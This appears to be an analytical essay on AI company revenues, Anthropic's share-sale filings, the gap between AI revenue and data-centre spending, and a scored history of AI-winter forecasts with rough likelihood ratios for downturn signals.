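Revenue figures for AI companies vary greatly in quality. Audited annual accounts are the best, followed in order by quarterly figures in legal filings, company announcements, and figures reporters get from unnamed sources. The table includes all four kinds.

| Company and period | Amount | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Revenue for the year | Audited |
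| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Revenue for the quarter | Company filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | over $65 billion | Run rate | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, 2025 | over $20 billion | Run rate | Stated by its finance chief |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | over $40 billion | Run rate | Press reports |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | Annual recurring revenue | Unnamed sources |
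| OpenAI, November 2026 | about $50 billion | Annualised revenue | Press reports |
| Microsoft's AI business, January 2025 | $13 billion | Run rate | Stated by the company |

Anthropic's figures come mainly from the documents for its share sale. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the usual notice that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not vouched for its accuracy, but investors can sue over false statements. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, which is fairly consistent with the earlier run rate of more than $65 billion reported in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

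Reports of OpenAI's revenue conflict. In September, Axios put its recurring revenue at close to $70 billion, but reports cited by Xinhua two months later put annualised revenue at $50 billion, nearly 20% below target. That shortfall implies a target of about $62 billion, which OpenAI would already have passed in September if the Axios figure was right. The reports may define revenue differently, or one may be wrong. The lower figure is safer to use because it is more consistent with the $40 billion reported in August.

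Cloud companies' AI sales are even harder to measure. Their audited accounts give cloud revenue as a whole, and executives choose when to announce AI run rates and how to define them. Microsoft's figure of $13 billion is nearly two years old. Meta mostly uses AI to improve its own products, so any return appears in its advertising revenue, where outsiders can't separate it.

Adding cloud sales to those of model developers would also count some money twice. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic spent about 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, much of it with cloud companies.

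OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about $118 billion a year from customers. If they spent 55% of that on computing, the owners of the equipment would receive about $65 billion a year. Most of the chips in use today date from before 2026, so it is fairer to compare this income with earlier spending. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) implies that the four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. To support that spending, equipment owners would need to receive $205 billion a year for five years, and the $65 billion would cover about a third of that. The rest must come from other cloud customers, gains in advertising and search, or future growth.

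### The revenue gap of 2024

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, made the best-known earlier estimate of this kind in *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024). He started with Nvidia's expected yearly chip sales of $150 billion and doubled them, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubled the result so that the companies using the computing power could keep half of their revenue, which gave $600 billion in required revenue. Cahn generously assumed that the industry had about $100 billion of AI revenue, leaving a gap of $500 billion.

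Cahn's estimate compared a lifetime cost with a yearly income. In a 2023 version, he had described the required revenue as a total over the life of the chips. If the $600 billion is also a lifetime total, it comes to $120 billion a year over five years, and most of the gap disappears, though his allowance for existing revenue was far above what AI companies were earning in 2024.

Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have passed the $100 billion in revenue that Cahn allowed for all AI companies, but spending has grown too. Wang and Chen cite Nvidia data-centre sales of $75.2 billion in one quarter of 2026, which by Cahn's method would require $1.2 trillion in revenue. They also cite a Goldman Sachs model in which yearly AI capex reaches about $1.6 trillion in 2031. A revenue gap can persist for years if investors expect revenue to catch up, so its size in any one year is a poor guide to when they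 will stop investing.

### Anthropic's growth and losses

Anthropic's share-sale filing in October 2026 and its amendment a week later gave outsiders their first detailed look at a leading AI developer's accounts. Au concluded from them that quarterly revenue growth had slowed from about 145% to 45%, and that the first-half loss was mostly a non-cash accounting effect.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026) to $11.555 billion in the second and $16.956 billion in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Quarterly growth therefore slowed from 144% to 47%, as Nolan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The slightly lower figure of 45% for the third quarter probably comes from preliminary revenue of $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz (2026) discussed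 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* before the amendment appeared.

The slowdown looks less unusual over a longer period. The table combines the filing's quarterly figures with the 2025 total from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Added since previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 376 | | |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 411 | 109% |
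| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 595 | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 658 | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 2,691 | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 6,824 | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 5,401 | 47% |

Growth had also slowed to 48% at the end of 2025, but it more than doubled within three months, so that slowdown was not a sign of weak demand. The latest slowdown differs because Anthropic also added less revenue than in the quarter before. Price cuts and discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million, but even without them it would have been smaller than the second quarter's.

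The slowdown may have been sharper than it appears from the quarterly figures. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) dated that run rate to the end of July. If the run rate was July's revenue multiplied by twelve, Anthropic earned about $5.4 billion that month and averaged $5.8 billion a month in August and September, about 6% more. Most of the quarter's growth would then have come before August. This is weak evidence because it rests on one unnamed source and a guess at how the run rate was calculated.

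Mowshowitz blames the missing revenue on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', and mentions claims that customers use less AI over the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If he is right about the models, some of the missing revenue went to OpenAI and other competitors, and the shortfall would be weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole.

Au is also right about the loss. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and $72.4 billion of that, or 90%, came from a change in the value of its convertible notes and similar contracts. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion in exchange for a claim on shares and the company's value then triples, the claim is worth $3 billion, and the company must record a $2 billion loss even though it has paid nothing. The operating loss,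 which leaves out these changes, was $693 million.

Under this rule, a company's reported losses grow as investors become more optimistic. If Anthropic's value had fallen, the notes would have produced a gain. Record net losses at AI developers can therefore reflect investor optimism rather than trouble, so operating results are a better guide for forecasters.

Those results worsened in the third quarter, from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes that charge and share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, but Mint's *The biggest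 takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses deepened while Anthropic briefly made a profit.

Some of Anthropic's revenue may not last. The company estimates that 5–7% of this year's revenue came from customers who broke its rules, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these customers include rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average.

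### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About $69.8 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with almost all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Contracts worth $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the total, have unmet conditions or include a right to terminate. Some others are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the computing power.

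Revenue must grow at a minimum rate to cover these payments. Computing costs were about 55% of revenue in the first half and, judging from the nine-month increase in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, about 58% in the third quarter. The next table compares the $69.8 billion with revenue over the same twelve months at different growth rates.

| Growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Payments due as share of revenue |
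|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68 billion | 103% |
| 10% | $87 billion | 81% |
| 24% | $120 billion | 58% |
| 47% | $195 billion | 36% |

Anthropic's revenue needs to grow by about 24% a quarter, half its latest rate, to keep these payments at the share of revenue it now spends on computing. The required rate could be higher if the company keeps renting extra capacity at short notice, or lower if some of the payments buy equipment it will use for years.

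Slower growth would not quickly stop Anthropic from making its payments. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its November listing and the private placements alongside it raised more than $107 billion, of which the founders received about $2 billion. The two sums would cover more than half of everything due by the end of 2030, even without any money from customers. According to Au, Burry found another source of funding in the filing. Anthropic can issue debt to the chipmaker Broadcom, or to a partner Broadcom names, to finance equipment rent, and the lender may be able to convert that debt into shares.

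A shortfall would probably show up first as fewer new contracts, since Anthropic can decline to sign them. The cloud companies and neoclouds expecting those contracts would then face a slowdown before Anthropic missed a payment. Investors may already see this difference between Anthropic and its suppliers. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, while Brad Gerstner, an early investor in the company, told a conference that week that his firm had trimmed its holdings in AI infrastructure.

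### Do customers get their money's worth?

Whether customers keep paying for AI depends on what they gain from it. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the widest measure of business use of AI in the United States. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million firms and surveys a sixth of them every two weeks. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, while the survey question stayed the same.

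The Census figure counts a small shop the same as a bank, so it is a poor measure of revenue. Anthropic's sales come mostly from large accounts. About 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the previous year, and the number spending at least $100,000 rose from 950 to 11,900. In the summer of 2025 the survey showed the share of larger firms using AI dropping from about 14% to 12%, and some commentators thought companies were giving up on it. That was a false alarm, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue is now twelve times what it was then.

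*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of managers by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates, and AI can save a company money without raising its profit if competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers. Even so, a year of wider use should have raised the share if the gains were large and easy to see.

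Software is the best place to look for such gains because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the effect of AI tools from writing code to releasing software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck could explain the difference. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take as long as before. The whole job then takes 77% of the original time, so a team can release 30% more. The match is only approximate, because the 2.8 comes from the largest of the estimates, a 180% increase.

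AI companies charge for activity. In the first nine months of 2026, services billed by use brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue. A customer whose developers write nearly three times as much code may pay for all of it, but it earns money only from what it releases and sells. AI companies' revenue can grow faster than their customers' gains for some time, until finance departments compare the two. It can also fall quickly, because customers who pay by use can cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end.

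The most quoted evidence of poor returns is weak. *The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from senior managers at conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects.

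The figure depends on what the researchers counted as failure. They reported that 60% of organisations had considered specialised AI tools, 20% had tried one in a pilot and 5% had put one into full use with a measurable effect. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and many of those counted as failures never ran one. The researchers looked for returns about six months after a pilot, which is early to judge a change in how a company works. Far more organisations, nearly 40%, had deployed general chatbots. The project behind the report also develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommended similar tools.

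Many executives shared the doubts even if the number was wrong. *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, 2025) described company projects stuck in "pilot purgatory" and buyers who questioned their returns. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Goldman that clients were adjusting their plans but had not pulled back. Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG considered the pilots a normal stage of testing. Spending over the following year supports Curran and Hall, but it does not show that buyers were wrong to doubt their returns.

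### Patterns that would warn of a downturn

Customers leaving or spending less would be the most direct warning. Software companies track this with net revenue retention:

net revenue retention = revenue now from last year's customers ÷ revenue then from the same customers

Anthropic reported revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Retention changes too slowly to warn of a downturn. If Anthropic's revenue had stopped growing in September, fourth-quarter revenue would still be more than eight times that of a year before, and retention would probably look excellent. The amount of revenue added each quarter would show the change at once. That amount has fallen once so far, and a second fall would be harder to attribute to a series of weak models.

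Any such fall needs checking against competitors' sales, because a large customer that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI hurts one company but leaves the industry's income about the same. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* reports that Anthropic warned of customers cutting spending or switching to cheaper or open-source models. Such a switch would be more serious, because the money would leave the companies paying for most of the new data centres.

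Falling prices are a warning only if use fails to make up for them. If the price falls by a share p, revenue holds steady when:

rise in volume = p ÷ (1 − p)

To keep revenue the same, use must rise 43% after a 30% price cut and double after a 50% cut. At Anthropic, the $600 million lost to price cuts and discounts was about 3% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been, while use, valued at the old prices, grew by about 52%. That growth was far more than was needed to offset the cuts, so these figures are not a warning sign. Offsetting lower prices will get harder as cheaper models improve. A customer that moved its work to a model costing a seventh as much, as OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol does on some everyday tasks, would need to do seven times as much work with it to spend the same amount.

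Revenue can also keep growing, but too slowly to pay back the spending on schedule. Between the end of 2025 and late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together added about $90 billion in yearly revenue, using the lower figure for OpenAI. That is about a quarter of the $363 billion that each further year of building at the 2026 rate requires, although other companies' AI sales and savings also count towards it. If the two companies added less next year while builders spent more, investors would have to finance a larger share of the cost for longer. Investors have done this since 2023 and could continue for a while, but borrowers such as CoreWeave would have to pay more to borrow for longer.

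## How past forecasts used these signals, and how much weight each earns

People have forecast a collapse in AI funding since at least 1984. Unlike histories of the AI winters, these forecasts show how each signal looked before the outcome was known. Many did not say when the collapse would come or how large it would be, so scoring them requires a rule. A reasonable rule is to use each forecaster's own deadline, or three years if they gave none, and to count a fall of at least half in yearly AI investment as a downturn, as Grunewald did. Investment data for the 1980s are too poor to apply that threshold, so forecasts from that period have to be scored against the usual dates of the second AI winter.

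### The 1984 panel

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel in Austin, Texas, on whether people expected too much of AI. Popular accounts credit the panel with predicting the order of events in an AI winter. *AI winter* (2021), a copy of Wikipedia's article on the blog A Medley of Potpourri, describes a chain reaction in which researchers become pessimistic, then the press does, then funders make severe cuts, and finally serious research ends. It names Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky as the two researchers who warned the business world.

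The published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), contains no such chain. Minsky is not a named speaker and comes up only when the journalist Mitchell Waldrop mentions a seminar they had both attended that week. Schank, a Yale researcher, did speak, but he told the audience that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant". The familiar sequence may come from another session or from someone's later memory of this one.

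Schank's own forecast gave no date and began with large companies. Xerox, Hewlett-Packard, Texas Instruments, Exxon and others had set up AI groups, and he thought many of their staff had learned the subject from a book. He predicted that when the groups produced less than expected, company presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the DARPA officials who understood the research.

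Two McDermotts sat on the panel, and later accounts disagree about which of them gave the warning. It was Drew McDermott of Yale who described funding collapsing within five years. Writers often treat this as a prediction, but he was sketching a worst case, and added that he did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built the expert system R1, doubted the whole premise. He went through four mistaken expectations that customers might have:

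- what AI systems could do
- how much training their builders needed
- how many projects would succeed
- how often a finished system would make mistakes

He argued that customers disappointed in any of these ways would become better informed and keep paying. When someone in the audience asked for successful expert systems other than R1, he named several but admitted he did not know how much money they saved.

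Ron Ohlander of DARPA made the most testable forecast. He expected a shake-out among makers of AI machines and expert-system companies soon, and thought the government would maintain or increase its funding. The market for Lisp machines collapsed three years later, while federal AI spending more than doubled between 1984 and 1988. Ohlander had the advantage of knowing which programmes the armed services had already approved.

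He was less reliable about the longer term. Asked whether DARPA might repeat its 1970s cut to speech research, he put the chances at "nil". KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an unsigned online history whose figures should be treated with some caution, reports that DARPA raised its expert-systems funding from $3.6 million to $5.2 million between 1986 and 1988, then cut it by 42% to $3 million in 1989–90.

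### Warnings from 2008 to 2020

*Avoiding Another AI Winter* (Hendler, 2008) asked whether another winter was coming and answered, "Not if we take action now." Nobody can score that forecast, because either outcome could be explained by whether researchers acted. Later writers have made more use of Hendler's point that cuts in government funding take years to hurt, because existing research programmes continue until their money runs out. Laboratories therefore shrink several years after the cuts, too late to give early warning.

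The most widely read warning of the following decade was Filip Piekniewski's *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), which had nearly a quarter of a million views within six months. Piekniewski, an AI researcher, combined several signals. One was that prominent scientists had gone quiet. As an example, he counted Andrew Ng's tweets, which fell from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in the first five months of 2018. But the rate had also almost halved between 2014 and 2015, then more than doubled the next year, so it probably reflected little beyond Ng's tweeting habits.

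Piekniewski's technical argument was that extra computing power no longer improved deep learning, the training of large neural networks, enough to justify its use. Models had perhaps a thousand times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, as the best image classifier of 2012, but he did not think they were even a hundred times as capable. Mind Matters (2019) quoted a similar view from Facebook's head of AI, who said that the field would hit a wall and "in many ways we already have." About six months later, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model whose abilities came largely from its size.

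Piekniewski's case was stronger on self-driving cars. Nvidia's test car in California could not go ten miles without a human taking over, and an Uber car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The industry did miss its targets, but investors kept funding it. Self-driving companies raised more than $12 billion in 2021, well above their yearly average for the previous decade, according to figures Grunewald collected.

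Piekniewski compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, almost certain to come but impossible to time. In *AI winter addendum* (Piekniewski, 2018), he denied having said that hype was fading and wrote that it was "cracking" instead. That October, in *AI winter* (Piekniewski, 2018), he called hype a lagging indicator. This was reasonable, but it let him discount sold-out conferences while still counting fewer tweets as support for his forecast. The October post also mentioned Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that AI had not yet solved. Three days later, he added an update saying that OpenAI had solved it.

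Newspapers and magazines repeated the warning, which made the evidence look broader than it was. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) relied on the same Arizona crash and on Piekniewski. Piekniewski's October post quoted a tweet by François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural-network software, saying that progress was the slowest in five years. Sebastian Schuchmann quoted the same tweet ten months later, so treating the two as separate warnings would count Chollet's impression twice.

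Schuchmann's article, *Probability of an Approaching AI Winter* (August 2019), which Salem Press' *Seasons of AI* reprints, was more systematic. He drew three causes from the earlier winters and checked whether each was present:

- **Expectations.** Public figures were promising far more than researchers expected. In a 2017 survey, 352 machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years.
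- **Funding.** Governments saw themselves in a race, and large companies were spending more on AI than the whole industry had been worth in the 1980s.
- **Technical limits.** Models failed on unfamiliar data and needed a great deal of it, though researchers were making progress on both problems.

He concluded that funding looked stable, but that technical limits and very high expectations "may" lead to another winter. Despite the title, he gave no probability. He was right about funding, and his method of checking each cause separately was sound. His technical criticisms have held up least well. He cited Chollet's argument that a deep-learning system could never learn to program from any number of labelled code examples, because programming requires reasoning. METR now tests AI agents on software tasks that take skilled people hours.

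Schuchmann also considered conference attendance. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, described attendance soaring during the expert-systems boom of the mid-1980s. Salem Press reported more than 6,000 attendees at one conference in 1986 and 2,000 at the same conference in 1991. By 2019 the largest AI conferences had reached or passed the 1980s peak. Attendance normally rises in any boom, so a rise cannot help to date the boom's end. A fall might, but attendance is as likely to fall after funding does as before it.

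Several commentators were more optimistic. In The Next Web's *Autumn is coming* (2019), Jeff Bigham of Carnegie Mellon expected an "AI autumn" that would bring a harvest of useful products. *AI Winter Sets In* (DeepLearning.AI, 2019) reported fears that DeepMind's $570 million cost to its parent company might lead to a wider loss of confidence, but found little sign of a winter. A participant in AIhub's *Can we avoid another AI winter* (2020) was also optimistic, but said that government funding drying up would be a serious sign of a winter.

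Bayesian Investor's blog post *Another AI Winter?* (December 2019) was the best-constructed forecast of this period. It gave a 10% chance that AI as a whole would clearly decline over about five years, a 40% chance that it clearly would not, and a 50% chance that the answer would be ambiguous. Corporate investment in AI then rose to a record in 2021 and fell by 44% over the next two years while the technology advanced rapidly, so "ambiguous" is a fair description of the outcome.

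A Brier score measures such forecasts. It adds up the squared differences between each probability and what happened, counting the outcome that occurred as 1 and the others as 0, so a lower score is better:

(0.5 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.42

If the outcome was a clear no, the blog's forecast would score 0.62, only slightly better than the 0.67 from giving each answer one chance in three. The forecast's weakness is that it put half the probability on an answer that leaves room for argument. A separate prediction, that AI researchers would spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019, was much clearer and proved easily correct.

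### The disagreement of 2023

William Eden argued in a Twitter thread that another AI winter was approaching. Grunewald answered him on 27 March 2023 in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*. Events since then have tested each of Eden's three main arguments.

Eden thought AI was too unreliable to be worth much, because the parts of the economy that could accept answers that were correct 99% of the time were not where most of the value lay. Grunewald replied that models are unreliable mainly at the edge of their abilities, and that later models do the same tasks dependably. For example, GPT-3 had sorted lists of five single-digit numbers correctly in 10 of 50 attempts, while a later version correctly sorted all five lists he tried, each with ten numbers. That is a tiny test, but customers have since paid for systems that fail far more than 1% of the time, because a person can check the work or because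 a failure does little harm.

Eden's second argument was that AI would not get much better, chiefly because computer chips would stop improving at their old rate. Grunewald thought chips would keep improving in other ways. Both arguments were about chip design, but much of the progress since has come from buying more chips. Eden's concern is therefore now about money, since a company that improves its models by spending more needs investors who will keep paying.

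The third argument, about profit, remains unresolved. Eden cited estimates that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a Google search. Grunewald answered that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every 2.1 years, which would close a threefold gap in about 3.3 years and a fivefold gap in about 4.9. He added that OpenAI expected $1 billion of revenue in 2024. Its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, so demand was much stronger than Eden had supposed. But OpenAI still loses money, and AI companies' revenue does not yet cover the cost of the data centres they use.

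Eden gave no date or size for the fall. By March 2026, three years after Grunewald's reply, no downturn had followed, so the warning counts as a false alarm under the three-year rule.

Grunewald's 5% chance of a 50% drawdown by 2030 is low compared with history. Two winters began in the 67 years between the field's founding in 1956 and his post, a rate of about 3% a year. At that rate, the chance of another beginning in the nearly seven years before 2030 would be about 18%, or about 10% if Haigh is right that the 1970s winter did not happen. Grunewald could reasonably go lower because people now pay for AI products. But one reader thought a huge fall in investment was well over 30% likely, because investment booms and busts happen even when a technology keeps improving.

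Start-up funding gives a rough idea of what would prove Grunewald wrong soon. If the tracker's total for 2026 is about $599 billion, yearly funding would halve in 2027 if it averaged less than $75 billion a quarter. That is more than 25% below the already depressed third quarter of 2026. Grunewald used a different series, so this is only a guide.

Other forecasters in 2023 relied on hype alone. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) pointed to billboards around San Francisco, business plans that mentioned AI without using any, and newspapers full of AI stories. He wrote in December, at the end of the year when corporate investment reached its low. According to Futurism's *Money Trouble*, Chollet warned that hype, rather than revenue data, was driving investment. His complaint was more useful because revenue figures could address it, and they have partly done so.

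### The warnings of autumn 2025

Talk of an AI winter returned after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The IBM podcast episode *Google Antitrust, Anthropic's USD 183B leap* discussed it alongside Anthropic's new $13 billion funding round. Goldman preferred the term "cold snap". Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* started with Nvidia's share price, which it considered probably the clearest measure of optimism about AI. The price had risen sixteenfold in three years.

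The entrepreneur Faisal Hoque separated the claims more carefully. According to Slashdot's *There Isn't an AI Bubble*, he argued that there were three bubbles, including a speculative one in asset prices and an infrastructure one in equipment that might never run at full capacity. He compared the second to nineteenth-century railway building. The first forecast can be tested against share prices within months, while the second depends on how much customers use the data centres over several years.

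A year later, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was twelve times as high, and the four largest builders planned to spend about 75% more on capex than in 2025. Anyone who expected a downturn within a year was wrong. But a three-year forecast made in autumn 2025 runs until late 2028, and the stress among neoclouds in late 2026 fits Hoque's infrastructure bubble much better than it fits the complaint that GPT-5 was disappointing.

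### Forecasts that depend on computing power

Bayesian Investor argued in 2019 that the growth in computing power used for AI was unsustainable, and that this almost guaranteed slower progress within a few years. Companies instead found the money to keep increasing computing power. The current version of the argument is that if chips, electricity or money run short after about 2030, computing power will grow more slowly, progress will slow with it, and some of the investors who paid for rapid progress will leave, causing a partial winter.

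This forecast applies only if growth in computing power slows. The chance of a partial winter by that route is the probability of a slowdown multiplied by the probability of a partial winter if one happens. With invented figures of 60% and 40%, it would be 24%.

The forecast will also be hard to score because a funding downturn would itself slow the growth of computing power, so the condition could result from the event it was meant to predict. A fair test would require the slowdown to come first and have a separate cause, such as an electricity shortage. "Partial" also needs a number, since falls of 25% and 45% would affect indebted builders very differently. Of the forecasts still open, only Grunewald's specifies both a size and a deadline.

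### The scorecard

The table applies the 50% threshold and the three-year rule, except where a forecaster set a different period. Hoque represents the warnings of autumn 2025, and the 2021 post on search interest is listed as AI Futures.

| Date | Forecaster | Main signals | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Drew McDermott | High expectations, researchers' unease | Collapse within five years, but unlikely | Wrong: second winter from 1987 |
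| 1984 | Schank | Weak AI groups in large companies | Disappointed companies turn the government against AI | Hit, though the route is unproven |
| 1984 | Ohlander | Approved military programmes | Companies shaken out, federal money sustained | Right to 1988 |
| 2008 | Hendler | Government funding | Winter unless researchers act | Cannot be scored |
| May 2018 | Piekniewski | Quiet researchers, returns to computing power, self-driving cars | Winter, no date | False alarm |
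| April 2019 | Bigham | Useful products | No winter | Right |
| August 2019 | Schuchmann | Expectations, funding, technical limits | Winter possible | Too hedged to score |
| 2019 | *AI Winter Sets In* | Revenue, continuing research | No winter | Right |
| December 2019 | Bayesian Investor | Computing power, venture funding, attendance | 10% clear decline in about five years | Ambiguous, as it thought likeliest |
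| March 2021 | AI Futures | Flat search interest | Winter, no date | False alarm (hit at 40%) |
| Early 2023 | Eden | Reliability, hardware, profit | Winter, no date | False alarm |
| March 2023 | *The Prospect of an AI Winter* | The same, with paying users | 5% by 2030 | Not yet due |
| December 2023 | Doctorow | Hype | Bubble, no date | False alarm |
| September 2025 | Hoque | Share prices, infrastructure | Bubble, no date | Not yet due |

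Five warnings have passed their deadlines. One was correct and four were false alarms, or two and three at a 40% threshold. Four people or groups offered reassurance with deadlines that have also passed, and three of them were right. Two other forecasts cannot be scored, two have not reached their deadlines, and the blog that gave three probabilities is in a separate category.

The counts are small, and the one forecast counted as correct was scored somewhat generously. Schank predicted that complaints to the Pentagon would lead to a funding collapse, but federal AI money was still rising when the Lisp machine market failed. The selection also favours forecasts that became famous. Piekniewski's post spread because it was alarming, and someone who wrote in 2018 that nothing much would happen probably had fewer readers.

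### Which signals turned first

Before the first winter, the earliest signs were official action and, in one part of the field, technical doubts. The Mansfield Amendment dates from 1969, and the British Science Research Council was worried about cost from about 1971, before the Lighthill report and the cuts that followed it. Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks, in 1969. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, major funding for neural networks was hard to find through the 1970s and into the early 1980s. Customer demand could not serve as a warning sign because there were almost no customers, and there is no good data series on press coverage.

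The second winter had a different order.

| Signal | When it turned |
|---|---|
| Researchers' unease | By 1984 |
| Buyers of Lisp machines | By 1987 |
| Press coverage of AI | From about 1987 |
| DARPA's basic research funding | 1988 |
| Press worry about lack of progress | Peaked in 1988 |
| DARPA's expert-systems funding | 1989–90, according to KubeDojo |

The popular version of the 1984 chain is roughly correct about the first and last steps, since researchers worried first and most federal cuts came last. It leaves out customers, who turned away at about the same time as the press and directly affected companies' income. Schank's version, which began with disappointed businesses, better describes the private side of the collapse. However, buyers left because of the price of rival workstations, which he had not mentioned.

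The two AI winters had few early signs in common. Official reviews were an early sign of the first, but federal funding kept growing after Congress's technology office criticised expert systems in 1985. Researchers' unease was an early sign of the second, but researchers have also been uneasy in most years since 2018.

### What has produced false alarms since 2018

Gloom and hype have been the least reliable signals. As far as the data show, AI investment did not halve in any of the six three-year periods from 2009 to 2026, yet each of the last three contained a prominent warning. Even if such warnings came before every real downturn, their likelihood ratio could be no higher than 2, because they also appeared in at least half of the quiet periods. A thorough search for warnings from 2009 to 2017 would probably lower that limit.

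Missed promises come next, with self-driving cars and GPT-5 as the main examples. Technical limits have been a poor signal because, although the limits critics described in 2018 and 2019 were often real, researchers found ways round them before a grant or funding round would have run out. Falling share prices have misled forecasters too. Bayesian Investor noted that Nvidia went through a moderate bubble that ended in 2018, and that its revenue then fell slightly. AI investment reached a record three years later.

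Government funding has produced few false alarms since 2018, largely because it has rarely signaled a downturn. Britain's decision to shelve computing projects in 2024 was one false alarm, and it lasted less than a year. Credit costs have no track record as a signal of AI downturns because earlier AI booms did not depend on bonds.

The next table gives rough likelihood ratios for a funding downturn within three years. There are too few cases to estimate them statistically, so they are judgements based on the record and on how directly each signal affects funding.

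| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hype, search interest or researchers' gloom | 1–1.2 | Present in most recent years |
| Missed public promises | 1–1.3 | Funding survived most of them |
| Statistical tests for explosive prices | 1–1.2 | A new technology can trigger them without a bubble |
| Critical official reviews or stricter grant rules | 1.2–1.5 | Mixed record, and governments now supply less of the money |
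| Steep rise in an industry's share prices | 1.5–3 | Good evidence for share crashes, weaker for investment |
| Much higher borrowing costs for data-centre builders | 1.5–3 | Lenders can stop projects, but the largest builders have other money |
| Two quarters of falling revenue growth in dollars across the industry | 2–4 | Affects lenders, shareholders and builders' own plans |

The last two rows have the least evidence behind them. Their ratios are fairly high because both signals can reduce spending directly. A company has to stop building if it cannot refinance its loans, but it can set a new deadline if its chief executive misses one. The ratio in the share-price row is well below the 7 that Greenwood and colleagues' figures imply after a 100% run-up, because their figures are for a fall in share prices, and prices can crash without investment halving.

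### An illustrative update

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. A 10% chance of a downturn within three years means odds of 1 to 9. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles those odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. A second signal, equally strong and independent of the first, doubles them again to 4 to 9, or about 31%.

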